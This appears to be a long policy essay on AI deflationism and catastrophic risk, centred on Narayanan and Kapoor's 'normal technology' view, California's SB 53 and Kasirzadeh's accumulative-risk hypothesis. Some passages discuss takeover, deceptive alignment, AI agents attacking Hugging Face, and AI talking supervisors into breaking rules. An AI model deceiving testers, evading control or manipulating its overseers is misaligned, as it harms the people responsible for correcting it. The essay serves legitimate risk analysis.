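# Which Catastrophic Risks AI Deflationists Accept

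## Deflationism about AI and the meaning of catastrophic risk

Deflationism about AI is the view that artificial intelligence systems lack minds, understanding or goals of their own. The debate is mostly about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train an LLM to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs write fluently enough that many users treat them as people, which deflationists think is a mistake.

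Many deflationists also warn that AI could do great damage, which some readers find odd because a system that only predicts text seems harmless. Much of the oddness goes away once "deflationist" and "catastrophe" are defined more precisely. "Deflationist" can refer to several claims, some of which can be true while others are false, and "catastrophe" can refer to an accident that kills fifty people or to human extinction.

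### Four denials

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an inflationist as someone who thinks that at least some talk of an LLM's mental states is accurate or appropriate, and a deflationist as someone who denies this. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that the distinction is rough, since most writers argue about one capacity at a time. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, for instance, denied in 2020 that language models understand meaning, which is a narrower claim than denying that they have any mental states. A later version of the paper (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) softens the definition, so that deflationists are only "more sceptical" of such talk.

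Deflationists about AI minds tend to argue in one of two ways. Some point to brittle performance. When a model solves a puzzle but fails after someone rewords it, they suspect that it memorised the answer. Others argue that a model produces humanlike sentences because developers trained it on human sentences, so the sentences are poor evidence of a mind.

Grzankowski and colleagues find neither argument decisive. Some failures have mundane explanations. For example, models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks of several letters, so the error is closer to poor eyesight than to poor reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues defend the modest view that ordinary talk of an LLM's knowledge, beliefs and desires is somewhat justified, but that talk of conscious experience calls for much more caution.

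A reader who accepts that could go further and deny that an LLM experiences anything, yet still say that it wants things in a functional sense. People who play against a chess program, for example, assume that it is trying to win, though hardly anybody thinks it has an inner life.

A person can deny that AI has goals while granting that it understands a great deal. A lawyer might think, for example, that an LLM grasps a contract as well as she does but has no stake in what happens to the contract. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025) works with a milder version of this view in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. He assumes that AI will match or beat people at many tasks, and that AI agents will pursue limited targets (a drone its quarry, an AI chief executive the share price) without becoming insatiable. He does not argue for this, but he lists reasons it might turn out so: insatiable agents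 may behave too unpredictably to be useful, tools with a person in charge may work better, or regulators may step in.

Whether current methods lead to human-level ability is an engineering question. Someone could believe that machines will one day think and want things, but that LLMs will not lead to them and the right design does not exist yet.

Not everyone accepts that what an AI can do and whether it has a mind are separate questions. In *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, the journalist Jesse Singal reprints an exchange with the writer Osita Nwanevu. Singal held that competence at tasks matters most for the economy, whatever goes on "under the hood". Nwanevu answered that to ask whether AI can reason is also to ask, "Can it be a tool for doctors or a doctor?" He has a point, since a system without understanding ought to fail more often in unfamiliar cases. But that is a prediction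 about performance, which we can test without first settling what a mind is.

The last deflationist claim is that AI does not shape the future independently of what people choose. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend it in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology fixes its own social consequences, and they expect AI's effects to arrive over decades because organisations change slowly. They write that this argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". So a person can accept any forecast of AI's capabilities and still hold that institutions set the pace of its effects. Conversely, someone may regard AI as mindless software and still think that competition between firms and states will drive its adoption whatever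 anybody decides.

These claims affect the case for catastrophic risk in different ways. Denying that machines have minds rules out almost none of the harms, because the classic AI disaster scenarios don't require a mind. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) writes that an extremely capable system might hurt people "not out of malice" but as a step towards its programmed objective. Denying that machines have goals challenges that scenario, but not the risk of a criminal using a chatbot. Doubts about current methods limit what anyone, including criminals, could be expected to do with AI, but they also make it seem more reckless to put AI in charge of anything important. Denying that AI drives history implies only that people could still prevent the harm, whatever its size.

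### A label that few critics use

No prominent critic seems to call themselves a deflationist. The sociologist Mark Carrigan comes closest in a 2024 blog post, *What would it mean to take a deflationary stance towards Generative AI?*, though he tries out the stance more than he declares it. He takes the term from the philosopher Richard Rorty's style of recovering the practical questions behind overblown debates, and suggests starting by describing generative AI as "software" that has attracted a great deal of money and excitement. Most others who use the word disagree with the view. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, also call it "Justaism", after the habit of saying that LLMs are "just" next-token predictors.

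The critics often reject labels. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan said in a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk. He counted existential threats among the "valid things to worry about" but doubted that they could arrive within a year or two. He and Kapoor had already renamed their newsletter, previously called *AI Snake Oil*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they wanted to write less about present-day AI and more about the medium term, and that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education writer Audrey Watters (2026) rejects the phrase "normal technology" as well.

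Bender (2026) objects to the name of the field, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or imminent. She also objects to press coverage, and Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* takes up her complaint that journalists believe industry insiders and consign critics to the "sceptics box".

Opponents use ruder names for deflationists. Mounk's title is *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, and Singal writes of "denialism on the left". Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) sorts the public into power users, "doubters" who still see glitchy chatbots, and "resisters" who understand AI and want no part of it. A critic can be part doubter and part resister, doubting that a chatbot understands anything and opposing its use because it works well enough to sell.

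Anyone who publicly holds that AI systems lack minds, understanding or goals is a deflationist to that extent, whatever they are called. Some deflationists credit AI with considerable abilities. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom many readers would call a sceptic, writes that LLMs have developed "general abilities for using language". In *When it Comes to AI*, the computer scientist Cal Newport mocks a commentator who reasoned from a chatbot's fluency to a childlike mind, and from there to a conscious machine. Newport compares the commentator to people who explained lightning by the anger of the gods. He also says there that the technology carries risks and needs a cool-headed response.

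### Two yardsticks for catastrophe

California law sets a low threshold for catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 22757.11(c) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

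Size alone does not suffice. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

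The legislature also excluded information that people can already find elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The figure of 50 people is a judgement call. An earlier draft set it at more than 100, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

A deflationist can use this definition without giving up any of their views. The bill describes an AI model as a system that produces outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", which doesn't require any view about desire, and investigators can establish that a program escaped its controls without asking about its mental states. The billion-dollar threshold is also fairly high. The WannaCry malware attack, which Bales cites, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, far less than a billion dollars.

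The statute's usefulness as a yardstick is limited by how much it leaves out. The law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the focus is not on bias, misinformation or privacy. The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up slowly. If a hospital network adopted a flawed model that botched drug orders and killed sixty patients, the deaths would pass the threshold but could still fall outside the definition, because plain malfunction is not on the list of conduct. Lawful military or surveillance use by the federal government is excluded however much harm it causes.

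Human extinction sets a high threshold for what counts as a catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May 2023, contains the one-sentence statement that made this threshold famous: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement was deliberately short because, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and a short statement might help.

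The sentence was also too short to give a mechanism, so people with quite different fears could sign it. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that when a news outlet asked the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, how AI might threaten whole societies, his list included people using AI to create bioweapons. That route requires a person who wants to kill and a capable tool. The extinction warnings of September 2026, by contrast, told a more specific story. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the labs were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Amber Sinha, 2026) dismissed the alarm as panic over "rogue synthetic minds"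 that misdirects public concern. Someone could agree with Sinha about Coxon's story and still accept the bioweapons risk Hendrycks described, so it is worth asking which of the two each critic means to reject.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Existential risk includes more than extinction. Kasirzadeh uses the term for outcomes that either end humanity or cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive, and Bales, following the philosopher Toby Ord, includes a permanent dystopian dictatorship. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways an existential catastrophe could happen. Under the decisive hypothesis, it is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down the systems a society depends on, such as markets, democratic institutions and trust between citizens. The society can survive each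 disruption, but eventually these systems are so weak that a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one to the next, and the society cannot recover.

The distinction matters because people usually treat the two sets of worries as separate. Kasirzadeh recalls a 2023 interview in which Hinton said that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of language models, and that he did not think hers were "existentially serious". If the accumulative hypothesis is right, Hinton drew that contrast too quickly, because disinformation, surveillance and insecure software could be early stages of an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would develop entirely through human institutions, with no role for machine goals.

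The weak point of the hypothesis is the word "unrecoverable", because societies often recover from bad decades. Kasirzadeh lists sources for finding the critical threshold (risk assessments, historical precedent, expert opinion, monitoring) but leaves the task of setting it to others, so we cannot yet use the hypothesis to judge how close a given country is. Bales's polycrisis model has a similar gap. He breaks it into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will make one another much worse, and the total will amount to an existential catastrophe. The first is easy to accept. He argues only that the other two are plausible, and he deliberately leaves aside benefits such as better cyber defence. He also assumes that AI keeps improving fast, so a critic who doubts current methods can use the structure of his argument, but the argument will probably be weaker.

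Neither standard works well for gradual collapse. A society could decline for thirty years without a single incident that met California's definition, and nobody would see the extinction risk until late in the process.

### The harms that critics accept

Four kinds of harm recur in the critics' warnings. One is misuse, which is harm that people cause deliberately with AI. Bales's examples include phishing, malware and a chatbot that might help a group make a biological weapon the group could not have made alone.

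Concentration of power means that a few firms or governments gain control over AI, and through it over people. Facial recognition lets a state pick protesters out of a crowd and watch far more people than it could pay officers to watch. If machines replace enough workers, wages may fall and workers may lose some of their leverage over employers.

Fragility is the exposure of a society or institution to failure because it relies on unreliable or uniform systems. Accidents happen without AI, but Bales suggests two ways AI could make matters worse. It might make more mistakes than people and still win the contract because it is cheap, or it might make fewer mistakes but support so many connected services that one failure brings them all down. The first possibility also helps answer a common complaint against critics of AI. A 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon argued that Bender and her co-author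 Alex Hanna contradict themselves when they call AI tools useless and also blame them for lost jobs, since nobody would want output that was truly garbage. But a buyer may want poor output if it costs a tenth as much. The complaint does apply to anyone who says the tools do nothing at all.

Epistemic harm is damage to people's ability to know what is true and whom to trust. Bales reported in early 2025 that LLM text was already about as persuasive as human writing, though he thought disinformation campaigns had probably done little to change election results so far. Deception may not be the main problem. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* describes AI-made political pictures that fool nobody, such as deportations in the style of an animated film or Donald Trump as the next pope. They are meant to stir up emotion and crowd out honest argument.

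The fifth risk, takeover, in which AI systems seize power from people, is contested. Kasirzadeh sets out the two theses behind the usual argument for it. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, especially staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips therefore kills the people who might turn it off. Neither thesis involves consciousness, but both assume a system that holds a final goal and pursues it through long plans. Deflationists dispute this assumption.

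Loss of control is less severe than takeover, though the two are easy to confuse. It means that an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, in a way they cannot reliably stop or correct. A program could do this for a few hours because of a badly configured test, without seizing power over anyone.

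## AI as normal technology: Narayanan and Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that an AI accident could, in certain circumstances, bring down a civilisation. This fits with their description of AI as a "normal technology", because their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute counts electricity and the internet as normal too. They use the phrase to describe AI as it is now, to predict how it will develop in the foreseeable future, and to recommend how people should treat it. Their account covers what they see as the median outcome, and they give no probabilities.

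Narayanan and Kapoor wrote partly in reply to a familiar argument about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. According to this argument, AI systems will become more and more capable, capable systems will acquire power, and people will then lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, has to follow. Modern people have roughly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think the right comparison is between an AI system working alone and people who also use AI. They expect the people to keep up in nearly everything that matters.

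Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit how much power AI systems get than try to give powerful systems safe goals, which is mainly what researchers who fear superintelligence do. They think ordinary institutions can enforce those limits.

### Accidents and arms races

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems will fail and hurt people without anybody intending it. They hold the companies that build and deploy the systems responsible, expect customers to abandon products that fail too often, and want safety regulation where market pressure falls short. Most of their technical defences come from older branches of engineering. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, a circuit breaker halts it when it crosses a set limit, and the principle of least privilege gives a program access only to what its job requires. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because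 either the person would soon approve decisions without checking them or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect caution to slow the use of AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Their example is a tool that the health-software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already diagnosed. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign of how hard it is to validate complex models, which gives hospitals a reason to adopt them slowly. The case also shows that a bad model can pass validation and reach patients.

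Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception to their confidence about accidents. A company that neglects safety may eventually go out of business, but if it is big and powerful enough "it might take down civilization with it". They call it "certainly possible" that a single AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) could control almost every consumer device and destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They answer that such concentration of power is a bigger problem than the accident, and that policy should favour decentralisation so that no company gets into that position. This is sensible, but their optimism about accidents then depends on the market staying fairly decentralised, because they have no separate argument that the accident won't happen.

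Narayanan and Kapoor define an arms race as a competition in which companies or countries deploy increasingly powerful AI without adequate oversight, so that careless competitors drive out careful ones. They think such races may well happen and that history shows how to end them. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mines neglected safety while others bore the cost of injuries. Regulators then made the companies bear that cost, which removed the incentive to race. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, known for caution, has the best safety results and has outlasted more reckless rivals. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

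Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a contrasting case. TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds that rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, regulators were slow to act, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds do. Investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but it is hard to trace a country's political troubles to a feed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so they want regulators to start collecting evidence early, sector by sector.

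Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for a race between countries, because a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly hurts itself. They point out that nuclear power never had an arms race, and that fear of local accidents held it back in many countries. Nuclear weapons did have one, but Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and its own dynamics, though they agree that it is an area of concern. The exclusion is reasonable in an essay that is already long, but it leaves out the uses of AI that governments have most reason to rush, so the essay is not evidence that AI in general is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

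### Misuse and the phishing example

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about terrorism, cyberwarfare and attacks on democracy than about superintelligence. They disagree with many safety researchers about the remedy. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many people regard this as the main protection against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will always be a weak protection, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have.

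Suppose a criminal wants to trick an employee of a large company into giving up a password. The criminal's software scans social media for employees who have posted personal details, asks a language model to write each of them a persuasive email, and uses whatever passwords come back. Because the criminal's own code connects these steps, the model receives only requests for persuasive emails, which marketers also make every day. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless to the marketers, but granting them would help the criminal.

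The defences that work against phishing operate outside the AI model, where the attack arrives. Email services filter suspicious messages, browsers warn about malicious websites, operating systems block unauthorised access, and companies train their staff. Engineers developed these defences against human criminals, and most of them don't depend on who wrote the email. By the same reasoning, Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen existing programmes for finding software flaws to counter hacking, and screen purchases of dangerous materials to counter biological weapons. They also want defenders to have powerful AI. Google, for instance, found more vulnerabilities in open-source software after adding language models to its testing tools.

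Narayanan and Kapoor say the danger of bioweapons is real, but that bioterrorism is not an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk". Terrorists will probably find some use for language models, as people in most fields do, but information about bioweapons is already online. The comparison with the internet is weaker if AI models are good at looking at someone's failed experiment and suggesting what went wrong, which a website can't do.

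### Why they call misalignment "speculative"

Narayanan and Kapoor define a misaligned AI as one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. Nobody intends harm, and the system follows its design or its user's command, but those instructions didn't capture what the developer or user wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, using "speculative" in a precise sense.

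Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is really zero and further research could tell us. Their definition covers the risk from YR4, an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a roughly 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a definite path, so unless people intervened, the true chance was either 0 or 100 per cent. The 2 per cent reflected only the astronomers' imperfect measurements, and better measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk in this sense. An analyst may put the risk over the next decade at 10 per cent, but no measurement can settle how crises that haven't happened yet will turn out.

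Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish risks that clearly exist from risks that might be zero. They don't say outright which group bioterrorism and cyberattacks belong to, but both fit the first, since criminals constantly break into computer networks and somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. They think the risk of catastrophic misalignment might be zero, because the best-known scenarios rest on doubtful assumptions about how organisations use technology. Before Bostrom's paperclip maximiser could seize the world's resources, somebody would have to give it control of something important, and its owners would first have tried it on smaller jobs. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

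This argument works well for a system that takes instructions too literally, because that fault shows up in small tasks, but less well for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and badly once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models. They regard it as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception. This reply assumes that detection will improve at least as fast as deception, rather than that organisations will weed out bad systems through ordinary trial and error, and they offer little evidence for that assumption. They revised part of their position in September 2026, after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

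The comparison with the asteroid is also weak. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on anyone's decisions, but the danger from AI depends on what companies build, what they connect it to and how their rivals respond, so it seems more like nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor ought to agree, since they reject technological determinism. They could reply that one part of the question does resemble the asteroid, because if current training methods never produce systems that seek power, the risk from such systems is zero whatever people decide. That reply is fair, but it covers only part of the uncertainty.

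A speculative risk can also be large. The two per cent chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth was a good reason to keep watching it, and would have been a good reason to prepare to deflect it if the measurements had stayed ambiguous.

### The case against probabilities of doom

People who work on AI safety often use estimates of the chance of catastrophe to decide on policy. They multiply the value of each possible outcome, good or bad, by its probability, add up the results for each policy, and choose the policy with the highest total. Narayanan and Kapoor think this method can't work for AI.

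Narayanan and Kapoor recognise two ways to ground a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more. The other parts of the calculation are just as unreliable. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits that people lose when a government restricts AI. Some people also treat human extinction as almost infinitely bad because of all the future lives it would prevent, and calculations that include infinities tend to give absurd results.

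Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A law requiring a licence to develop AI would fail that test if its only justification were one group's estimate of the chance of extinction. They recall that California's earlier AI safety bill drew opposition both from companies protecting their interests and from scholars who found the justification unconvincing and thought the government was exceeding its authority.

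The complaint about false precision is fair. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, for instance, isn't based on a record of past cases. But people who decline to give a number still have to judge how likely the catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor's "median outcome" is a claim about probability, and we can infer little from it about the worst 5 per cent of futures, which is where an extinction would be. A policymaker could accept their account of the median and still want to spend a lot of money guarding against the worst outcomes.

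Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if one's main assumptions are wrong. This doesn't require anyone to agree on a risk estimate. They depart from this approach in one case, discussed below with open models.

### Why they rank systemic risks higher

A systemic risk is a large-scale social harm that no single event or system causes. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, inequality, a weakened press, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance. They place these harms below the catastrophic level, but they say the harms become "far more important than the catastrophic ones" if AI is normal technology. This ranking mostly reflects how sure they are about the causes. People and organisations already use new technologies to advance their own interests, and AI will amplify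 existing instabilities, so these harms don't depend on a new mechanism. The Industrial Revolution, for example, brought harsh working conditions in fast-growing cities and helped to produce both industrial capitalism and Marxism.

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they should have been clearer about how to handle diffuse harms of this kind. AI companions and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that flattering chatbots may feed, had surprised most observers, but the election manipulation many people had predicted hadn't materialised. They concluded that governments should prepare to react quickly, since nobody can forecast social effects well enough to prevent them all.

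Narayanan and Kapoor connect the systemic risks to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but they worry less than she does about attackers and more about "the current path of capitalism", and they doubt that the result will be existential. They don't argue for this doubt, and they need to, because their list of risks includes the concentration of power and help for authoritarian governments, and Bales, for one, counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Past dictatorships have ended, often because soldiers, officials or workers stopped cooperating. A government with automated surveillance and labour might not need their cooperation as much.

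The distinction between systemic and catastrophic harm is also less clear than the ranking suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor rank concentration of power below the catastrophic harms, but in their own accident scenario it turns a software failure into a disaster for civilisation.

### Resilience against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They also want governments to reject nonproliferation, a policy of limiting who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences for developers, or a ban on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

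Narayanan and Kapoor first object that governments couldn't enforce nonproliferation. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods, and even an expensive model costs little for a government. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so inspectors would have to watch more and more data centres. Criminals, meanwhile, would ignore the licensing rules.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting access to the strongest models would be dangerous even if it worked. A few companies would control those models, and many products would depend on the same ones. They compare this with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relied on restricting access would have few other defences once somebody leaked a model's weights. Fewer outside researchers would also have the deep access that safety research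 needs.

Most of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose are uncontroversial and would help however AI develops. These include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report incidents, shielding whistleblowers and building early-warning systems. They also want governments to promote competition, partly through open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend doing it "cautiously" and being ready to change course. This recommendation relies on their judgement of how unlikely superintelligence is, so they can't present it as a policy that everybody has reason to accept.

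### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI and jobs but rejected their account of its dangers. He pointed out that unemployment was still below 5 per cent and that even jobs which seemed vulnerable to automation were growing. He was much gloomier about cyber and biological risks, arguing that because AI developers don't know in advance what their models will be able to do, governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

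Narayanan and Kapoor answered in a second essay, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They began by separating their arguments about jobs and misuse. Their forecast about jobs depends on organisations adopting AI slowly, but their view of misuse does not, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". It depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society has prepared.

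Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rough transition. They write that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk", because many have weak defences. They recall the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. To prepare, they want AI-assisted security testing for organisations that can't afford their own, and rewards for experts who report flaws in public systems as well as in tech companies' products.

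Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the internet's history as reassurance. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that feed software strange inputs until something breaks, and they find flaws on a scale no human team could match. Fuzzers became a core defensive tool, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems under test. The US government tried to restrict encryption software, but courts and officials eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

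Narayanan and Kapoor call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They say the case for such measures must be stronger than for ordinary ones. Nuclear nonproliferation met that standard at enormous cost, and was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can delay proliferation by a few months at most.

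Narayanan and Kapoor concede the weakest part of their reply. Resilience takes many agencies working together over years, and they describe the US federal government as poor at such work. They are therefore recommending the policy that Washington is least likely to carry out well. This doesn't make nonproliferation a better long-term plan, but it affects how useful a delay would be. A few extra months would help a lot if hospitals used them to fix their systems, but little otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their remaining disagreement with Thompson is mainly about how strict and lasting the restrictions should be.

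Biological weapons are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor than hacking, and some critics argue that biosecurity breaks the analogy with past technologies. Electricity and the internet did a great deal of damage, but neither gave a small group the means to kill millions of people. Defence is also slower, because a new vaccine takes months to develop and make even when everything goes well, while a software company can send a fix to every customer within days. A phishing filter is useful even if it misses 1 per cent of phishing emails, but a single engineered pandemic could be a catastrophe even if the authorities had stopped the previous 99 attempts.

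Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a biological attack involves many steps that require more than information. The attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, meaning skills that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now, whether or not AI is involved. This is a strong argument for screening, but it is a reason not to worry about AI in particular only if the know-how stays hard to teach, and chatbots are increasingly good at patient, step-by-step coaching. If they could teach it, screening would be the main barrier left, and it would work only if nearly every supplier in the world took part.

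### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions in 2025. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly people working in teams with simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. In both cases, they argued that the outcomes contain a lot of unavoidable randomness and that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can do.

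Recent evidence casts some doubt on the persuasion prediction. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Their AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

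The new donation result doesn't strictly refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier experiment that asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily and a donation is weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The same criticism applies to the new donations. But the result does more to undermine the reason behind their prediction. If professional canvassers had been close to the limit of persuasion, no system could have raised nearly three times as much as they did. Narayanan and Kapoor would now have to argue that people are near the limit in dangerous cases although they are far from it in ordinary ones, and they haven't given a reason to think so.

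The prediction about forecasting is less secure. In 2026 an AI system won a Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. But winning one tournament takes luck as well as skill, and the prediction was about teams of trained people with software, who are harder to beat than individual entrants. The Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but still trailed superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. It projected from the trend that models would match them around the middle of 2027. The prediction has held so far, but it has no end date and the trend is against it.

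These predictions also support their view of risk. They wrote that controlling AI would be much easier if it isn't much more capable than people who use AI, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". Operators who can't resist a system's arguments can't supervise it well. The new results make it harder to dismiss the possibility that AI could talk a trained supervisor into breaking the rules, though they don't show that it can.

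### Fast takeoff and the METR report

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject "fast takeoff", a scenario in which AI improves itself and soon far exceeds human ability. In 2025 they allowed that such recursive self-improvement might be possible, but thought AI research would more likely be automated gradually. In any case, they argued, the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look so far at whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024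 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the benchmark result behind the estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants and remained in charge, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

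There are good reasons to be cautious about the result. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, company co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said the details would give others a road map for going faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark as right or wrong, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Employees reported that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae.

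Many people drew alarming conclusions anyway. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't work on the report, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. She called this the naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months".

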